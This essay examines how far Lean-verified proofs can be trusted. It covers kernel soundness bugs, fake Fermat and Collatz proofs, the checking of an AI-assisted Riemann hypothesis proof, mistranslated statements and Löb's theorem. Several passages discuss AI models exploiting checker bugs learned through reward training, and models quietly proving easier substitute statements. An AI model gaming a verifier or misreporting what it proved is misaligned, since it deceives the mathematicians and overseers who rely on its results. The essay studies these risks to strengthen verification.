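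People rarely write long proofs in this form. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes how a large, extensible program called the elaborator translates what a person or an AI has written into primitive terms, which a much smaller program called the kernel then checks. The elaborator can run tactics, which are programs that search for proofs. If an unintentional bug in a tactic produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it and the user loses only some time.

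### What is left to trust

The trusted base includes the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system, the hardware, and the logic. It also includes the statement being proved, since the kernel can't check whether that statement means what its readers think it means.

Lean is a general-purpose programming language as well as a proof checker, so a file containing a proof can run other code while Lean processes it. A dishonest author can use that code to attack the checker. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in Lean, or in the project being checked, can spoil the verification.

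For this reason, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones. It treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. It then sets out four checks of increasing strictness.

| Check | What it adds | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | Catches gaps in this theorem's own proof and honest bugs in tactics | That the imported files have no gaps or bad axioms |
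| Axiom listing | Catches gaps and extra assumptions in everything the theorem relies on | That the authors of imported files are honest |
| Separate re-checking with lean4checker | Catches theorems that somebody added without sending them through the kernel | That nobody has corrupted the stored files or changed how Lean reads the statement |
| Comparator with an external checker | Catches malicious proofs, altered statements and bugs that only some of the checkers have | The logic, the trusted statement, Comparator itself, its sandbox, and that the checkers have no bug in common |

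The axiom listing command prints every assumption a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. An ordinary result uses at most three, which are standard parts of Lean's logic. If someone has left a gap in the proof, or in any result it relies on, the list includes an extra axiom. Extra axioms can be legitimate, because a mathematician may want to assume an earlier result that is too hard to formalise. But Rute (2025) told other Lean users that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

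In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed why the listing matters. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) displays a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem with blue ticks beside it. To save time, Lean can accept the result of a calculation from compiled code without the kernel repeating it. The compiled version of a function that cuts up strings of text behaved differently from its logical definition, and the fake proof used the difference. The kernel worked correctly. It had taken the compiled result as an axiom, which appears in the listing.

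Comparator goes further by keeping the author's code away from the program that checks the proof. The user writes the statement in their own file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop code from affecting the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof as plain data that can't run. Outside the sandbox, it compares the proved statement with the one in the user's file and replays the proof through Lean's kernel, an external checker, or both. The usual external checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

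Other people have written kernels, and the public Lean Kernel Arena compares them on the same tests. According to Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, one of them gave no wrong verdicts and checked Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 37 minutes. It failed to reach a verdict on a few files, including a large one on the Navier-Stokes and Euler equations.

### A compiler can corrupt what it compiles

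A kernel is small enough for an expert to read all of its source code. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why reading the source code is not quite enough.

Suppose an attacker changes a compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who read the source would notice. So the attacker makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it adds both changes to the result. They compile this version once and then delete both changes from the source, but the compiled compiler still contains them. When people use it to compile the clean source, they get another corrupted compiler, which goes on adding the secret password to login programs.

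A compiler corrupted in this way could also detect when it is compiling a proof kernel and make the kernel accept any proof that carries a hidden mark. The change would not appear in the kernel's source code.

David A. Wheeler worked out a partial defence in detail. An unrelated compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program compiles the same source again. If everything is in order, the final program should be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from that source. An attacker could pass this test only by corrupting both compilers.

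For a single proof, it is easier to run several checkers built with different compilers. Writing the checkers in different languages isn't enough, because their compilers may share software. The Rust compiler and Clang, a popular C++ compiler, both use LLVM to produce machine code. Thompson's attack would take a lot of work to get a false theorem accepted, and in 2026 there were easier ways to do that.

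### The bugs of 2026

In March a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq. The same search found bugs in some of Lean's independent checkers but none in its official kernel. By the summer at least one soundness bug was known in that kernel, so the search's failure to find any had not shown that the kernel was sound.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on July 22. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator.

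Three days later Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. It contained no gaps, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. It was a trick, and according to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, Kumar knew this and published it as part of the launch of his company, which uses a different, formally verified checker.

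skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces much of a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. The bug concerned nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its members. For example, a tree might be a node together with a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because trees occur inside an outer type, the list. To handle such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that its members never used, the parameter was missing from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. A user could therefore supply something meaningless, derive a contradiction from it, and use the contradiction to prove any statement.

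Nanoda did check that spot, but the old version had an unrelated bug. When an expression picked out one component of a structure, nanoda didn't verify the name of the structure's type. The fake proof used an expression that the old nanoda would accept and put it in the spot that Lean never checked.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", a statement that can't be true, and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day.

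Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that both bugs were discovered at that point because models had become good enough to find them.

De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the trick needed a different bug in each program, but that users must keep both programs up to date. This is fair, although it is not very reassuring that a single proof used both bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of that kernel's.

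Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, discussed the affair in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on Machine Logic. He acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that, for all he knew, "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow". The question in his title is a good one, because Lean's kernel has built-in rules for nested inductive types, while the main version of Isabelle leaves that work to a program outside the kernel. That program constructs the new type from simpler ones and the kernel checks each step, so a bug in the program normally makes the construction fail instead of producing a false theorem. Breitner has taken steps towards something similar for Lean by translating inductive types into simpler forms that a simpler kernel could check.

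The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated August 10, lists five soundness faults, including Hulin's and the one behind the fake disproof. Two of them could let a false theorem pass Comparator if the user ran it without an external checker.

### Accidents and attacks

None of this gives much reason to worry about honest proofs. For example, only a program that sent a malformed definition directly to the kernel could trigger the Collatz bug. Writing the same definition in the ordinary way would have produced an error message. A mathematician who makes an honest mistake is very unlikely to make exactly the one that the kernel fails to detect.

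An author who is looking for bugs doesn't need that luck. Let q be the probability that a checker has a soundness bug the author could find and use, and h the probability that an honest mistake happens to fall on such a bug. If k checkers are independent, an honest mistake gets past all of them with probability

(q × h)^k.

For a deliberate trick, h is 1, so the probability is at most q^k, and lower if the bugs can't all be used in the same proof. With q = 0.3 and h = 0.001, the figures are as follows.

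| Checkers | Honest mistake gets through | Deliberate trick gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.00000009 | 0.09 |
| 3 | about 3 in 100 billion | 0.027 |
| 5 | about 2 in 10^18 | 0.0024 |

I made up both inputs, though after the summer of 2026 a q of 0.3 doesn't look too high for an ordinary kernel. Each extra checker reduces the risk from honest mistakes by a factor of more than 3,000, but the risk from a determined cheat by a factor of only about three. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for having several kernels, that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is a strong argument about accidents, but a cheat can use a different bug for each kernel.

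The table also assumes that the checkers are independent. A bug they all share limits how much confidence extra checkers can add, as a shared blind spot does for human readers. The lean4lean port shows how checkers can share a bug even when they are written in different languages.

The right-hand column does not give the probability that an accepted theorem is false, because most authors aren't cheating. Suppose that one submission in 100 is an attempted trick and the rest are genuine. The probability that a submission is a trick is then about 3 in 1,000 after one checker has accepted it, and about 1 in 41,000 after five independent checkers have.

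People can also keep running new and better checkers on a published proof for years, while the file stays fixed. To remain undetected, a trick has to get past all of them, including those that don't exist yet. The fake Collatz disproof got past a week-old version of nanoda but failed on the current one.

An AI model could produce such a trick without anyone intending it. AI companies can train models by rewarding them whenever Lean accepts a proof. If a model happens on a bug during training, the reward will teach it to use that bug again. Max and Thomas, who wrote *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether something like this will fool people. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result passes Comparator, experienced Lean users examine it, and at least 48 hours go by before anyone finds that it is flawed.

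Max and Thomas both expect more soundness bugs and more cheating by AI models. Thomas, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, bets against Max because he thinks the cheating would be noticed. Any trick that relies on a kernel bug has to appear in the exported data, which can't run code or change itself, so people can safely examine it in many ways. For example, they could automatically convert each definition back to ordinary source code and see which ones Lean rejects. This would have exposed the fake Collatz disproof. Thomas is less sure that people would notice a small trick inside an enormous proof, since a model can easily write 100 million lines.

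His case seems the better one for a famous result, which many people will examine, but weaker for a routine lemma that somebody runs through one checker and never looks at again. The fake disproof also raised suspicion because its conclusion was surprising. A false proof of something everybody already believed would have raised less.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Nearly everybody already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and its proof is an enormous file written with an AI, so the proof needed the strictest checks available.

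The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. This would give precise limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no ordinary paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A person reading one line per second for 16 hours a day would need ten months to finish it.

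Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone describes as verified in Lean. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Alpöge had not written the statement himself. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that it is identical to the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. This takes away the simplest way to cheat, which is to prove something easier under the same name. (Whether a definition in a library says what mathematicians mean by it is a separate matter.)

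Dozens of people compiled the code. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules without errors and published a log of his checks. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a separate rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof. A stray hardware error or tampering on one computer would almost certainly have made the two files differ, but a corrupted compiler of the kind Thompson described would not have done so if both machines used it.

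The checkers used two independent comparison tools to confirm that the code proves the intended statements. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that both matched all five main theorems, which include the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The axiom listing showed only Lean's three standard axioms, so there was no hidden assumption like the one that exposed the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

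Buzzard's last question is the hardest, because nobody can list the bugs that nobody has found. What people can do is run the proof through as many different checkers as possible, and at least five accepted it:

- Lean's official kernel accepted every module. On November 22 it was still working through the complete export in a single run.
- Nanoda accepted the complete export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds.
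- Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.
- Lean4lean accepted every module. Five of them at first ran into a limit on the number of steps, but passed once Sutherland had raised it.
- Con-ron is among the checkers named in the joint statement that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued on November 21.

In that statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities certified that both the statement of the theorem and its proof are correct. They ran the checks on exported data, which code in Alpöge's files could not affect. They also pointed out that con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, which makes these two much harder to exploit than an ordinary kernel with a q of 0.3. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately recompiled the modules,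 examined the axioms and ran nanoda, which accepted 1,484,729 declarations according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. Even then, a single file would have to exploit all of the bugs at once, as the fake Collatz disproof did with two. Two of the checkers used here also have proofs of their own correctness. Sutherland put the chance that anything was amiss at approximately zero, and it is hard to see a reason to disagree. The Riemann hypothesis is proved, and the grounds for accepting it are better than those for most theorems whose proofs people have read.

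People were slower to understand the proof than to verify it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. Terence Tao stressed that mathematicians would need time to absorb it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

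A shorter version appeared on November 25. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, credits a team of mathematicians with compressing the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Six checkers accepted it. Those checks are not independent of the earlier ones, since the short proof comes from the long one and some of the same programs checked both. But the short version addresses Thomas's worry about a small trick in an enormous file, because there is far less text in which to hide one. Fifty people could divide it and read about 1,500 lines each.

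## Does the checked statement say what its readers think it says?

A kernel can't check whether a formal statement expresses the claim people had in mind, so a person has to read the statement and judge. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, recommends letting the verifier check the proof while a human checks the statement. Checking the statement is usually far less work, but a missed error in it can turn a deep theorem into a trivial one.

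### A theorem that is too easy

The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone writes it in Lean like this:

```
∀ N : Nat, ∃ p q : Nat, N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧
  p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4
```

In words, for every N there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, such that (p − q)² is at most 4. In ordinary mathematics this is the twin prime conjecture, since different primes above 2 are at least two apart. But Lean's type of natural numbers, "Nat", has no negative members, and Lean defines subtraction on it so that 11 − 13 is 0. Any two different primes above N therefore satisfy the statement if p is the smaller one, because (p − q)² is then 0. The proof needs nothing deeper than Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

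The formal statement is true, so the kernel would correctly accept this proof, and running more checkers would not reveal the mistake. The mistake is in the translation into Lean, and the author can fix it by converting p and q to integers before subtracting.

Lean has other conventions of this kind, because its functions must return a value for every input. It defines both division by zero and the least member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. Language models can also change the question more openly. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that they sometimes rewrite a problem as an easier one and prove that, without showing that the two are equivalent.

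### Reviewing a statement

To check what the statement says, a reviewer has to read it and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly. Definitions that appear only inside the proof don't matter, because a peculiar one may make the proof strange but doesn't change the statement it proves. A statement can therefore take a few minutes to read even if its proof is millions of lines long.

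Reading a translation doesn't always reveal its mistakes. In the *Annals* project, an AI audit found mistakes in 11 translations that people had already reviewed. Authors can also test a statement by changing it. Replacing the 4 in the twin prime example with 0 should make the statement obviously false, since two different numbers can't have a difference of zero. Lean would still accept a proof of it, which would alert the author to the problem.

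Definitions in a widely used library have been through many such tests, because people keep proving familiar theorems with them. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe developing the theory of these functions in Mathlib and proving Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. A badly wrong definition would probably have obstructed that proof. The article also gives a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, published 16 months before the hypothesis was proved. Mathlib's version explicitly excludes the point s = 1, where the zeta function has no value but Lean has to assign one.

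New definitions are riskier. If each had an independent 2% chance of a hidden fault (an invented figure), a statement that used 20 of them would have about a 33% chance of containing at least one fault.

The risk is much greater when an AI translates whole books. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had turned 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the translations. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry material, according to Brian Nugent, the system had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib. Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

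### A wrong proof becomes a right one

People use the word "autoformalisation" for two different tasks, and Bastounis and colleagues argue that people easily mistake success at one for success at the other. In proof-finding, somebody has already translated the theorem faithfully into Lean, and an AI uses a written proof as a guide to producing a Lean proof. The AI succeeds if Lean accepts the proof without gaps or extra axioms. In text translation, the AI has to preserve the meaning of every definition, lemma and argument, and Lean can't check whether it has.

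Their simplest example is the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a written proof that factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are non-negative. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)², which does prove the theorem. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it found this factorisation and returned a valid proof.

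Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might conclude that the written proof was correct. But the AI keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, which makes it more likely to replace a faulty argument from the written proof with a sound one, since a sound argument is easier to get accepted.

The model can also change a correct argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave it a valid proof that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative for a real symmetric matrix A. Their proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. The model skipped that step and produced a different, simpler proof, which writes the trace directly as the sum of the squares of A's entries.

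### The Navier–Stokes paper and its code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions in three dimensions can blow up in finite time, along with a Lean formalisation. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ.

One difference is in an estimate for a function F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. The operator N gives a function's rate of change in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ is its inverse. The estimate bounds the size of N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m. The paper's bound depends on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the Lean version's depends on those up to order m + 5.

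The extra derivative comes from a different way of adding up waves. Both proofs split F into waves, each with a frequency k. Applying N⁻¹ can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by about |k|^m. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave itself is no larger than about 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4), which leaves at most about

1/(1 + |k|)³.

The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, so the sum of these terms is finite, as it would be for any power above 2. The Lean proof uses a cruder lemma that needs a fourth power, which requires one more derivative of F. That derivative exists because F is smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order.

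The paper's estimate is therefore stronger than the one Lean checked, and the short argument for it looks right. An error in that argument would not affect the Lean proof, which never uses the stronger estimate.

A second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, used in showing that two solutions are the same. The paper's bound uses only a measure of the difference in velocity. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space, and its proof is substantially different. Neither bound is a weaker form of the other. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

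OpenAI said its code contains formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers. This description is fair if "results" means the main theorems, but it misleads readers who take it to cover every lemma and argument.

The Lean proof proves the blow-up theorem, as Bastounis and colleagues accept. They argue that the Lean check doesn't show the written proof to be right, but they don't claim the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

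A Lean check provides a little evidence for the written argument. Suppose a reader assigns probability 0.7 to the argument being right, 0.2 to the argument being wrong but the theorem true, and 0.1 to the theorem being false. A Lean proof rules out the last case. If such a proof is equally likely to be found in the other two cases, the probability that the written argument is right rises to 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The reader can now be nearly certain of the theorem, but a referee should still check the written argument.

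### Can a program always translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can do so for every possible text. A textbook might pick an equation with whole-number coefficients in n and at least nine other unknowns, define a as the least n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, set r = 1/(a + 1), and state that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, a doesn't exist and r is undefined, so a faithful translator should decline to translate the passage.

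No program can always determine whether *a* exists. For any computer program, we can choose equations of this kind so that the equation for *n* has a solution exactly when the program stops on input *n*. Then *a* exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Even if we had an oracle that could determine whether a program stops on any given input, trying the inputs one after another would settle the question only if there were an input on which the program runs forever. Otherwise the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer method works in every case, and that more elaborate definitions make the problem harder without limit.

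Lean doesn't warn when a definition refers to a number that doesn't exist. For example, the simpler equation x + y = n always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no least n without a solution. But Lean's convention for empty sets makes a equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and the code compiles.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate. Human translators have no general method for such cases either. Normally they would ask the author to prove that a exists, or add its existence as an explicit assumption. With that assumption, Lean would certify only that the equation holds if a exists, which is all the textbook had justified. The failure of Meta's project is better evidence of how hard translation is now, since ordinary textbooks contain few definitions like this one.

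Better tools could make comparison easier. In *Unit*, Coquand (2026) presents a proof checker that reports which definitions it had to unfold at each step. If the written proof uses a lemma without looking inside it but the checker has to unfold dozens of definitions, the formal proof may be using a different argument. Coquand acknowledges that this evidence is only local, and that a report can match the written proof even if the formal argument differs or the statement was translated wrongly.

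### Proof as a social process

The complaint that a formal check may miss what matters about a proof is much older than AI mathematics. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that a proof is a message, and only one step towards confidence in a theorem. A mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers who believe it restate it, generalise it and use it in other fields. Confidence grows as the theorem survives this process. The paper argued that long formal verifications of programs can't go through the same process because nobody can really read them, so people have to believe them blindly or not at all.

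One example from De Millo and colleagues seems to support the opposite view. An American and a Japanese team had reached contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an algebraic object used to study shapes. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, although at least one proof had to be wrong. A third team then produced a proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese team withdrew to reconsider. De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof by itself adds little to confidence. But careful reading by highly motivated experts had also failed to find the error, and a formal proof of either result would have been very useful.

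The blog Computational Complexity (2021) recalls that the argument led to less funding for program verification and discouraged students from entering the field. Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* in 1979. He later credited the three with excellent observations but thought they had offered a false choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive supporters. *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton, 2019) discusses a similar complaint, from which it takes its title.

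### Who checks the definitions, and who checks the checker?

In their 2026 restatement, DeMillo and Lipton divide the case against automated proof into specification, regress and utility. They illustrate the specification problem with Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 for the vertices, edges and faces of a polyhedron. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler had no definition that excluded such shapes, and mathematicians took another century to find a suitable one. An AI that gets a definition subtly wrong could likewise produce a flawless proof of the wrong statement.

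This is the strongest of their three objections, as the twin prime example shows. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote the mathematician Yuri Manin, who thought inadequate definitions were usually the main difficulty in checking a proof. But formalising Euler's formula would have forced somebody to define "polyhedron". If the definition had allowed solids shaped like picture frames, no honest attempt at a proof could have succeeded, and the failure would have shown where to look. It is also fairly clear what people want to prove for most mathematical statements, according to Computational Complexity, whereas for a large program even that is hard to write down. DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that formal provers will always report failure for truly interesting theorems, but Lean had accepted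 a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem two months earlier.

Contrary to the regress objection, a mathematician who accepts a Lean proof doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote it, because the kernel checks the finished proof wherever it came from. Only the statement has to be translated faithfully into Lean. The mathematician does have to trust the checking software, but can run several independently written kernels. Hindustan Times adds that Lean's checker is rigidly literal while AI models are statistical, so using Lean to check an AI's proof is less circular than it sounds. Human referees are fallible too, and nobody stops trusting them because other people would have to check their work.

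DeMillo and Lipton also fear a "Single Point of Collapse". In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so one false statement in a shared library could let people prove anything. That is a real danger, but a program can recheck all of Mathlib in under an hour, much faster than anyone could recheck a shelf of journals.

A mistranslated statement is less dangerous than a false one. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a single mistranslation in Mathlib could invalidate everything built on it. But if the mistranslated statement is true as written in Lean, everything that follows from it is also true, although later theorems may mean something different from what their readers suppose.

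### What use is a proof nobody understands?

DeMillo and Lipton question whether a verified but unreadable proof is useful, even if the statement is right and the checker is perfect. They argue that such a proof conveys only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and compare this to knowing that a supercomputer can calculate π to the trillionth digit. They argue that proofs are valuable because people can learn methods from them and use those methods elsewhere.

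Learning only whether a statement is true can matter a great deal. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mattered to everyone who had relied on the hypothesis, whether or not they understood the new algorithm. Results conditional on a conjecture remain valid if the conjecture is false, as DeMillo and Lipton say, but only as conditional statements, and their conclusions lose that support. A certificate also helps people decide what to read. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians know that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is worth trying to understand because it came with a Lean formalisation. Such guidance is useful if human attention is as scarce as DeMillo and Lipton say.

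They are right, though, that verification doesn't provide understanding. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value, meaning that it can do what mathematicians want proofs to do. It isn't sufficient because a correct proof may establish something of no interest, or may be impossible to follow. They quote William Thurston, who thought that the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

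They describe valuable mistakes to show that correctness isn't necessary. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 launched algebraic topology, but it had so many errors that he wrote five supplements. He had claimed that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere (roughly, the same pattern of holes) must be a sphere. He later found a counterexample, which led him to the Poincaré conjecture and led other mathematicians to a century of important work.

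These examples show that a wrong proof can be worth reading, but not that it can justify believing its conclusion. Weatherall and Wolfson concede this. They say the justification comes from the whole process of testing, refining and connecting ideas, and generally not from a formal proof. That was a fair description of mathematics in February 2026. By late November, the main reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis was that computers had checked a proof that people did not yet understand.

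The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof matter because most people who want to understand a theorem will read the paper, not the code. The code justifies believing the theorem, but a student who learns a technique from the paper has only the paper's argument to rely on. Kevin Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

For the other part, DeMillo and Lipton challenge the companies to choose one result and send someone to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, defend its definitions and answer questions. This would be a good way to find out whether anyone understands the result and whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians wanted, though it would work poorly for checking a proof of several million lines.

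## Can a reasoner prove that its own proofs are trustworthy?

Con-leche and con-ron, two of the programs that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, come with formal proofs of their own correctness. Some program had to check those proofs too, and one could ask for a proof that that program is correct. This series of proofs would end if a system could prove that whatever it proves is true. No consistent system of the kind people use for mathematics can do this, even if its software has no bugs.

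### The reflection principle

Let T be a formal system, such as the axioms of set theory with the usual rules of inference, and write □S for the claim that T proves the statement S. The reflection principle for S is

□S → S,

or "if T proves S, then S is true". Anyone who trusts T completely accepts this for every S. The question is whether T can prove it.

T can easily prove reflection for some statements. It proves that 4,314 is even, so it also proves "if T proves that 4,314 is even, then 4,314 is even". Reflection is harder to prove for "4,315 is even". T proves that 4,315 is odd, so reflection here amounts to the claim that T does not prove that 4,315 is even. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this claim is true exactly when T is consistent.

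Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that T can't prove its own consistency if T is consistent. The theorem applies if a program could list T's axioms and T includes enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about its own proofs, encoded as numbers. An inconsistent system of this kind does prove its own consistency, so a proof in T that T is consistent would show that T is inconsistent.

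### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb settled the question for every S. His theorem is that if T proves □S → S, then T proves S. Besides enough arithmetic for self-reference, it needs three conditions on T, which hold for all statements A and B:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A. (A proof is a finite object, so T can verify it by calculation.)
- (b) T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
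- (c) T proves that if □A, then □□A.

Now suppose that T proves □S → S. Gödel's method of self-reference provides a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then S". The proof runs as follows:

1. T proves L → (□L → S), which is half of the equivalence.
2. By (a), T proves □(L → (□L → S)).
3. By (b), used twice, T proves □L → (□□L → □S).
4. By (c), T proves □L → □□L.
5. From lines 3 and 4, T proves □L → □S.
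6. T proves □S → S by supposition, so T proves □L → S.
7. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
8. By (a), T proves □L.
9. From lines 6 and 8, T proves S.

The proof uses the supposition about S only at line 6. If S is "4,315 is even", the theorem gives Gödel's result again, because a system that proves reflection for S also proves that 4,315 is even and is therefore inconsistent.

A consistent system of this kind can therefore prove "if this system proves S, then S" only when it already proves S, so the principle doesn't help establish S.

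### A limit without mistakes

Löb's proof does not depend on anyone making mistakes. A reasoner that applied every rule perfectly would face the same limit if its reasoning amounted to a system like T. Rereading or an independent check reduces Hume's doubts, which come from a record of mistakes, but running fifty kernels would not help T prove its reflection principle.

Löb's theorem is also not evidence that T is flawed, so it is no reason to lower one's credence in anything T proves. People who believe that set theory is consistent have other grounds, such as a century of heavy use without anyone finding a contradiction. They would need those grounds even if set theory proved its own consistency, since an inconsistent system also proves its own consistency.

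How much someone has to believe about T to accept a theorem it proves depends on the theorem. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes that T only has to be consistent if the theorem is what logicians call a Π₁ statement. A Π₁ statement asserts that every number passes some test a program can carry out. If it were false, some number would fail the test, and T could prove that by calculation. So if T also proved the statement, T would be inconsistent. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π₁ statement.

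The twin prime conjecture is not of this form. If there were a last pair of twin primes, no single calculation could show that it was the last. Consistency is then not enough, as Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show with an example in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. If set theory is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom "set theory is inconsistent", but the enlarged theory proves something false. Bresolin and Mamino therefore prove a stronger result, that Lean's logic proves exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as set theory with certain very large infinite sets added. Someone who accepts this extended set theory can therefore accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture.

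### Proofs about proof checkers

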